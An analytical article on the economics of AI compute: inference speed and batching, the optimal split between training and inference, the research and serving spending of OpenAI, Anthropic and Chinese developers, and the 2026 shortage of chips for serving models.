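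New hardware increases throughput at every reply speed. At 160 tokens per second on AgentX, Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt from its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as from the GB300. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. The GB300 has lost most of its throughput at that speed, so the ratio would probably be smaller for slower service. Part of the gain may come from reducing the delay in messages between chips, which is the bottleneck in Erdil's model. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin needs fewer back-and-forth messages to send data, and that the previous generation's links had several times the delay of those in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

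### Who pays for speed

A few years ago, a service that generated 10 tokens per second was fast enough, because people read at about that rate. That is too slow for agents, because nobody reads most of their output and each step has to wait for the one before.

AgentX's median number of turns per session is 43, and its median output is 444 tokens per turn. A session matching both medians would generate about 19,000 tokens. That takes 16 minutes at 20 tokens per second, 5 minutes at 60 and just under 2 at 180. Pauses between turns, mostly for tools, add nearly 3 minutes at any speed. A ninefold increase in token speed therefore makes the session only about four times as fast, even ignoring the wait for each first token. The gain may still matter a lot to a programmer waiting for the result, but it matters little for a job that runs overnight.

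Sellers can offer different speeds as separate products. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about OpenAI's Codex, matches AgentPerf's slowest tier to background tasks, its middle tier to interactive programming and its fastest to Codex's Fast Mode. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a seller who raised the speed from 103 to 168 tokens per second would have to charge three to four times as much per token to keep the same margin. Sellers can also use a smaller model to provide speed. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark writes more than 1,000 tokens per second but, according to Vaughan, gives up some depth of reasoning.

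Voice services need replies to start quickly more than they need a high token rate. People speak only a few words per second, so even slow decoding stays ahead of the voice, but a pause of several seconds before each reply would ruin a phone call. Nvidia gives the example of Pam.ai, whose agents handle calls for car dealerships. Operators of such services must keep long prompts from delaying short ones, which can mean leaving some capacity unused.

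Quilici and colleagues propose measuring speed by dividing the length of a reply by the total time it takes, including the wait for the first token. A 444-token reply written at 100 tokens per second takes about 4.4 seconds. If the user first waits 5 seconds, the effective speed is only 47 tokens per second. For short replies, cutting the initial wait can help more than faster decoding.

Robots have the strictest deadlines. A robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre while waiting half a second for an instruction, which may be wrong by the time it arrives. A robot can run a small model on its own chip for quick reactions and call a data centre only for slower planning, so it needs less low-latency inference from the shared pool.

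Jobs with no one waiting, such as labelling a large archive of documents, are at the other end of the curve. Quilici and colleagues say that most production services for agents start nine in ten replies within 0.2 to 5 seconds, and that waits beyond 5 to 10 seconds barely count as online service. They consider batch processing and very long-running agents the natural uses for slower, high-throughput settings.

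Batch work costs less to serve because the operator can collect requests until it has a large batch. In the ideal rack, a 1,000-token reply takes up 1.5 ms of the rack's time in a batch of 869 and 10.5 ms in a batch of 87. The operator can also run batch work when the chips would otherwise be idle. OpenAI launched a batch service in 2024 at half its usual price, with results due within 24 hours. Anthropic has similarly given subscribers lower quotas at peak hours and incentives to use its models at other times, according to Epoch AI.

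Accepting slower replies saves much less on long texts, because requests in a batch can share weight reads but not KV cache reads. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 has a cache of 360 kilobytes per token, so with 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they generate. At $2 per H100-hour, those reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens, no matter how many requests the operator batches together. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, so the equivalent cost is nearer $1.

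## How far can training and inference replace each other?

A developer can get better answers by training a better model or by using more computation for each answer, for instance by letting the model reason longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. To the extent that one can replace the other, the developer can move chips between training and inference without changing the quality of the answers.

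### Training longer to serve for less

Using more compute for training can reduce the compute needed for each answer. A training run's compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses per token multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used rule for choosing the model size and amount of data that give the best model for a given amount of training compute. A developer who expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which researchers call overtraining. This takes more training compute than following the rule to reach the same quality, but the chips then do less arithmetic and read fewer weights from memory for each token the model generates. Reading weights from memory is usually what limits decode speed.

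Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson of how far training and inference compute can replace each other. Overtraining can cut inference compute about fivefold at most, and doing so takes about 16 times the training compute. The model is then a fifth of the size, so it must be trained on roughly 80 times as much text, and that much good text may not exist.

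Going that far also saves compute only if the model is very heavily used. If the original model takes *T* compute to train and *I* to serve over its life, the smaller one takes 16*T* + *I*/5, so it uses less in total only when *I* is more than about 19 times *T*. Modest overtraining saves compute at much lower usage. At a constant exchange rate between training and inference compute, the first small step does so once *I* exceeds about 1.7 times *T*.

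### The cheapest split

Suppose that capability depends on

*a* log *T* + *b* log *I*,

where *a* and *b* measure how much capability rises for a given percentage increase in training or inference. The number of answers stays fixed, so a higher *I* means more computation per answer.

The developer wants to reach a given capability with the lowest total, *T* + *I*. Raising training compute by 1 per cent costs 0.01*T*. The developer can then cut inference by *a*/*b* per cent without losing capability, which saves 0.01*I* × *a*/*b*. Moving compute into training is worthwhile as long as the saving exceeds the cost, and the total is lowest when the two are equal:

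*T*/*I* = *a*/*b*.

A Lagrange multiplier gives the same answer. With a multiplier λ on the capability constraint, the conditions for a minimum are 1 = λ*a*/*T* and 1 = λ*b*/*I*, so *T*/*I* = *a*/*b*. Training's share of the total is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*). This ratio also gives the most capability from a pool of fixed size.

In the simplest case, a developer that increases training compute tenfold can cut inference compute tenfold and keep the same capability. It then minimizes total compute by splitting it equally between the two. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. By using 10 units on each instead, it would get the same capability with a total of 20 units rather than 101.

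If a 3.2-fold increase in training (half an order of magnitude) can replace a tenfold increase in inference, then *a* is twice *b*, and training should get twice as much as inference. A developer that splits 300 units equally can raise training by 26 per cent and cut inference by 37 per cent without changing capability. The total falls to about 283, with roughly 189 units for training and 95 for inference. If the developer starts with 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same shift raises the total to about 315, because the 200/100 split was already the best one.

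The last column of this table applies the formula to the estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson, taking each exchange rate as constant over its whole range:

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Training's best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16× | 5× | 37% |
| Pruning (deleting less useful weights) | 10× | 10× | 50% |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× | 50% |
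| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 10× | 28× | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 67% |

The techniques differ greatly in how far they let training and inference replace each other, but the best share of compute for training stays between about a third and two thirds. Giving one use ten times as much compute as the other would make sense only if one order of magnitude more compute for the first could replace about ten orders of magnitude for the second. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to devote similar amounts of compute to training and inference.

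A training run took close to as much compute as generating a year of OpenAI's output, and this coincidence prompted the analysis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training runs at the time used on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. A training run therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

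### Where the assumptions fail

A developer has to train a model before it knows how many people will use it, whereas Epoch AI's derivation assumes that it knows demand in advance. Suppose *a* equals *b*, and the developer plans to spend 100 units on training and 100 on inference. If demand turns out to be four times as high as planned, it spends 500 units in total. Had it known, it would have spent 200 units on training a more efficient model and 200 on inference. Underestimating demand changes the ratio of training to inference from 1:1 to 1:4 but adds only 25 per cent to the total. An uneven split is therefore weak evidence that a developer planned badly.

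The formula also covers only one model, while a developer trains many. Most research compute goes to experiments, whose results also improve later models, so no single *I* can be set against that compute. A large model can also generate training data for a smaller one, which then handles most requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, and when a model is replaced that quickly, its training compute is spread over fewer requests.

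The assumption of a smooth, stable exchange between training and inference has held up worst. Earlier models got limited benefit from writing more tokens. The reasoning models that arrived later in 2024 gained more because reinforcement learning had taught them to use those tokens to plan, check and correct their work, so *b* now depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Training and long reasoning can partly replace each other, but long reasoning helps much less if the model hasn't been trained to use it.

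### Training that consumes inference

Reinforcement learning also makes *T* and *I* harder to separate, because the model has to run inference to generate the attempts it learns from.

Generation takes a larger share of training time than of training operations. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if training uses each token once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. In the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, it takes about half the time of an average training step, or more. At half the time, each operation takes about three times as long in generation as in learning, because decode leaves arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory.

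Analysts have to allow for this when they convert operations into costs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate in pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 per cent. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, an operation occupies a chip about 2.3 times as long in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, or about 7 times as long with the appendix's range. These ranges are all modelling assumptions, and the gap between the two results shows how uncertain the cost is.

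A pool of chips split evenly between training and serving can therefore be doing mostly inference. Suppose a developer with such a pool spends half its training time on reinforcement learning, and 60 per cent of that half on generation. Generation for training then takes up 15 per cent of the pool, which brings inference to 65 per cent in total. The developer can move some of this generation to chips that serving isn't using, but at busy times the two compete for the same memory bandwidth.

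### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This is an estimate because OpenAI has not published the figures.

Until about September 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods then made tripling the post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute. Because post-training was so small, tripling it added little to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a model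 that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve, though it could also have got one by training a small model to imitate a large one.

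GPT-5 was cheaper only in its final training run. OpenAI's total research compute probably increased, since the company's projected spending on that compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The same cost-minimising argument implies that favouring post-training could save money only temporarily. If pretraining and post-training give equal gains for equal percentage increases, a developer should expand post-training until it costs as much as pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training budget would reach $20 million in four months and $200 million in eight. Further gains would then require a much larger total budget. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than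 GPT-4.5.

### The 2026 pretraining results

OpenAI has since published how well its models predict text, though not how much compute it used to train them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 per cent, and 0.76 to about 47 per cent.

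Loss measures the base model before reinforcement learning and says nothing about how well the finished model reasons at length. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports these values:

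| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together account for most of that gain. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so over this range post-training and inference more than made up for o3's weaker pretraining.

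In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, which evaluates frontier AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is far lower than that of any of the others. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

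Part of this may be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used compute that had built up in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and a large change from GPT-5.3 on.

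Anthropic's figures fit a mixture of catching up and real acceleration. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. According to the values in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.225 in November for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold from an unusually flat start. The two companies use different test texts, so only the changes within each series are comparable.

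Some critics suspect that OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of its test set, which is small and consists of code, on which developers increasingly focus their training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and found that their losses on the three correlated strongly. This makes the choice of code less worrying, but OpenAI's sample may still be too small to be reliable.

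### What better pretraining does to the split

Faster progress in pretraining doesn't necessarily mean that training should get a larger share of the chips. Suppose a better algorithm makes each unit of training compute as effective as ten were before. Capability then depends on *a* log(10*T*) + *b* log *I*, which is the old formula plus a constant, so the best ratio of training to inference compute is still *a*/*b*. If *a* equals *b*, the developer can reach the same capability with about a third as much compute for both training and inference. Training's best share rises only if *a* rises relative to *b*. If they start equal and *a* doubles, that share rises from a half to two thirds.

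Anthropic's account of its own models favours the first explanation. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. At a quarter of their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 47 days, and a million could do it in less than five. Final runs of that size leave most of a large developer's pool free, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

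The capability data don't clearly show a higher *a* either. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own has a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this ability and on pretraining to different degrees over time. In the formula, this would mean that OpenAI first gained mainly by raising *b* and then turned back to pretraining. If the hypothesis is right, the best split has moved back towards training since the first reasoning models, but nobody outside the company can say how far.

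Ivanov's rough estimate is that about half of the recent improvement in the best open-weight models was possible without better pretraining, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The estimate includes the effects of both better post-training and longer answers, and may not apply to the leading closed models.

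OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss would directly test how far developers can replace pretraining with other uses of compute. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that such a cap would push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour a cap but find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If developers responded as Kaplan predicts, they would need less of the arithmetic and long-distance networking that pretraining uses, and more of the memory bandwidth that serving depends on.

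## How do the largest developers divide their compute?

OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic still spent more on research than on serving in the first half of 2026. These figures measure spending rather than chips, because spending figures become public far more often than chip counts. They cover only a few companies, and Epoch AI is uncertain how Google and Meta divide their compute.

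| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3bn | $8.8bn | 49% | Press reports and a reported margin |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | Press reports of projections |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Most of $8.9bn | Under a third | Over half | Company filing |
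| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% | Company filing |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% | Company filing |

### OpenAI

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, which reporters at The Information and The New York Times saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make OpenAI's actual research bill for 2024 $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates them.

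Changing the two-year assumption has little effect. Research and training would take 69 per cent of the total with no spreading and 77 per cent with spreading over three years. The inference figure is less certain because the documents relied on projections for the last quarter. A later report put inference and hosting at $2.4 billion, which would lower research's share from 74 to 68 per cent.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts spending on research compute at $8.3 billion in 2025. It estimates inference costs at about $8.8 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue of about $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33 per cent. A separate press report of more than $8 billion supports this estimate. Inference costs therefore grew roughly four- or fivefold in a year, while spending on research compute grew by about two thirds.

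Only about $4.5 billion of the 2025 inference bill went on paying users. Leaving out the compute for free users would raise research's share from 49 to 65 per cent. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, nearly double the total for 2024, but an earlier report in the same publication had put the 2024 total at $300 million. Sevilla and colleagues think the larger figures include the compute for free users, which a company can record as advertising instead of inference.

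OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 offer a rough check on the $17.1 billion total for research and serving compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, reports costs of $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, which is near that total. However, OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and rents chips from other companies, so the match is little evidence of how compute is split between research and serving.

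OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Even if serving took two thirds of that, research would get about $17 billion, twice what it got in 2025.

### Anthropic

Epoch AI took its 2025 figures for Anthropic from The Information's report on the company's "optimistic" projections that December. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. A gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue implied $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat speculative", partly because it doesn't know exactly which accounting rules were used.

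Better evidence came on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of the compute spending went on serving customers.

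A third of the bill is just under $3 billion, so serving customers cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, down from the 60 cents implied by the 2025 figures. Some of that fall probably comes from the change of source, since a margin reported in the press and a line in a company filing may not cover the same costs. The treatment of free users could also explain part of it.

Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment published on 2 November. Compute and infrastructure for research and serving together cost $9.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That was 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent in the second quarter but still well below the first quarter's share, which was roughly 72 per cent when calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

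*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

Anthropic's third quarter also shows why a use's share of spending can differ from its share of chips. The company bought $5 billion of its compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gives these commitments as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. If short-term compute cost 50 per cent more per chip, spending half the money on it would buy only about 40 per cent of the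 chips, and the use that got those chips would have a larger share of spending than of chips.

### What research compute pays for

The final training run that produces a released model takes a small part of research compute. Epoch AI estimated that such runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their budgets were $216 million and $141 million respectively over the periods Epoch AI studied, far smaller than OpenAI's $5 billion.

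For most models, Epoch AI estimated the chip-hours used in the final training run by dividing the run's total operations by the number a chip realistically performs in an hour. It then multiplied the chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3 to estimate the cost. It compared each company's spending with the models released about a quarter later, because developers pay for training well before a release.

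The largest item for OpenAI was GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from the size of the cluster instead. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at the same range of rental prices. The geometric midpoints give about $390 million, most of the roughly $500 million total for final training runs. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, which would still be only 24 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

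The share of compute going to final training runs is least certain for MiniMax, because of its video model, Hailuo 02. Epoch AI estimates that Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That is a lower bound, since the calculation removes Hailuo's training runs but keeps the research behind them in the total. Adding back Hailuo 02 raises the share to roughly 16 per cent at the low cost estimate and 48 per cent at the high one.

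The rest of the money goes on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, trial runs that reduce the risk of a large run failing, and models the developer never releases. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs or while researchers fix bugs. If experiments are half as efficient, a final run with 10 per cent of the spending does about 18 per cent of the arithmetic.

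A company that copies a leader's successful ideas can skip some experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Epoch AI acknowledges that three companies are too few to settle the question.

Anthropic has begun to publish a different breakdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures by which the public could follow AI development. The company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its research compute and safety work about 6 per cent in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, particularly if a large training run was under way.

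Much of the AI-driven part is presumably inference, as is OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which probably overstates what the chips for it cost the company.

### What it cost to run GPT-5

OpenAI's finances are public only for the company as a whole, so Sevilla and colleagues couldn't isolate GPT-5. They studied everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were its leading models, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Revenue over those four months was about $6 billion. In March 2026 they revised their cost estimates, raising inference and lowering marketing:

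| Cost | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | $4bn | The period's share of annual inference spending, in proportion to revenue |
| Staff | $1bn | Headcount, visa filings and stock awards, with 40% assigned to serving |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2bn | 2024 spending, scaled up 1.6 to 2 times |

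Inference compute was by far the largest cost. After paying for it, OpenAI kept about 30 per cent of revenue (90 per cent interval: 25 to 45 per cent). After all four costs, its margin was about minus 5 per cent (interval: minus 30 to plus 10 per cent). OpenAI also owed Microsoft roughly a fifth of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues leave this out of both margins because they regard it as a way of dividing profits.

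The 40 per cent that the staff estimate assigns to serving is meant to match inference's share of compute, but that share is 51 per cent in the revised figures. Correcting it would add about $0.3 billion to costs and turn a rough break-even into a slightly clearer loss.

OpenAI didn't earn enough from serving GPT-5 to pay for the research that preceded it. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the company spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including salaries and data. They attribute 35 per cent of this, or about $5 billion, to the months between o3's release in April and GPT-5's in August. That share looks too high, because if spending grew 2.3-fold a year, as they assume, those months would account for about 29 per cent, or $4.3 billion. Either amount is more than twice the roughly $2 billion that OpenAI had left after paying for inference. The comparison slightly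 overstates the shortfall, because some of this research will also improve later models.

### Does inference take two thirds of AI compute?

The common claim that inference uses most AI compute appears to go back to the consultancy Deloitte. In its technology predictions for 2026, published in November 2025, Deloitte forecast that inference would take about two thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. The forecast covers the whole market in 2026, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's research share of 74 per cent in 2024.

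The rest of the market probably devotes a much smaller share of its compute to research than the leading developers do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five largest developers together probably used under half. If those five used 45 per cent and split it evenly between research and inference, while everyone else devoted a fifth to research and the rest to inference, then inference would take about 67 per cent of the world total. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and nobody has published a good measurement.

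The inference share of a single developer's compute also depends on what counts as its inference. OpenAI's figures exclude the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Including it might add about a quarter to the total, all of it inference.

Generation for reinforcement learning could count as inference too. If it takes 30 per cent of research compute, as in the earlier example of an evenly split pool, OpenAI's 2025 spending gives these shares:

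| What counts as inference | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own serving | 51% |
| OpenAI's and Microsoft's serving | 61% |
| OpenAI's own serving and generation for research | 66% |
| All three | 73% |

Inference could therefore plausibly account for two thirds of compute even at OpenAI, if generating output for research counts as inference. But that figure is a poor guide to the share of a developer's compute that serves customers, which was about half at OpenAI in 2025 if spending reflects how the chips were used.

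Inference doesn't reach two thirds of Anthropic's compute even on the wider definition. If serving took a third of the company's compute in the first half of 2026 and research took the rest, counting 30 per cent of research compute as inference would bring inference's share to about 53 per cent. Including any serving that Amazon or Google pays for would raise that figure.

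## Is demand outrunning supply, and who gives way?

In the first half of 2026, demand for the most capable models outgrew the supply of chips to run them. Developers tightened subscribers' limits, shut down products and rented chips from their rivals. By December some chip rents were falling and a few companies had spare servers, so the shortage no longer looked industry-wide.

### Supply and demand in tokens

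In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens all the GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all served a model like Kimi K2.6. It scaled its corrected estimate for a single rack up to about 48,000 racks. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000 input tokens per request.

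Epoch AI estimated how many tokens software engineers would use if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day if there were 25 input tokens for each output token. About 47 per cent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI every day. At these rates, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

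The two ranges overlap, so the levels alone don't show whether there is a shortage. The growth rates matter more. Epoch AI estimates that supply grows about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length. The number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and so has an estimate for all providers by Exponential View, a research newsletter. If supply starts at three times demand, then after a year supply has risen from 3 to 10.2 and demand from 1 to 10, and the surplus has almost gone. In general, if supply is *k* times demand, the surplus lasts

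ln *k* / ln(10/3.4) years.

This table applies the formula to both ends of Epoch AI's demand range:

| Input tokens per request | Supply (output tokens/s) | Surplus lasts, if demand is 0.2 billion/s | Surplus lasts, if demand is 4 billion/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 10 months | Demand is already 8 times supply |

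Even a hundredfold surplus would last little more than four years, but this result is sensitive to both growth rates. Li later estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a threefold surplus would last about 17 months instead of 12. If demand grew only fivefold a year and supply 3.4-fold, a threefold surplus would last nearly three years.

Tenfold growth is probably too high for this comparison, which needs the growth in demand at a fixed price and model size. Providers can't process more tokens than their chips can handle, so if the number of tokens grew tenfold while chip capacity grew 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of about three must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle. Epoch AI suggests that efficient small models made the growth possible. Some sellers also cut their prices over the period, which encouraged people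 to use more.

The figures for engineers have a different weakness. Apple's $300 is a ceiling, and few engineers anywhere are likely to reach it every day. Some companies also encouraged waste through internal leaderboards of token use. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Amazon and Meta shut theirs down in May. An Amazon executive admitted that employees had given AI pointless tasks to climb the rankings, according to *Token烧不动了？*, an article by 叶 on a Chinese financial news site.

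The supply figures have errors in both directions. The estimate covered chips with only about 40 per cent of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, so total supply was larger. But Epoch AI also assumes that all of these chips serve users, when developers use many for research. The lowest supply figure is too low for coding agents, because it assumes that the chips process all 128,000 input tokens afresh, while real agents reuse about 95 per cent of their input. The case in which demand already exceeds supply eightfold is therefore the least believable in the table.

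### The shortage of 2026

Anthropic's customers were among the first to notice a shortage. Early in the year Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Scientific American reports that in late March heavy users began reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. The magazine article *Silicon ceiling* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's service was down for around 30 minutes a day, or 2 per cent of the time.

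OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in March. *Silicon ceiling* says it did so to redirect scarce computing power. Alderson, a developer who blogged about the shortage that spring, treats this as a rumour but thinks it very likely, because generating video takes so much compute. The timing fits, since Codex had surged to four million weekly users.

The shortage also spread between companies. Alderson writes that when Claude Code tightened its limits or went down, people switched to Codex and other tools, adding to the load there. GitHub's chief operating officer reported that commits, the saved changes programmers make to shared code, were growing at an annual rate of about 14-fold. Commits are a crude measure of AI use, but this growth suggests that coding agents caught on suddenly.

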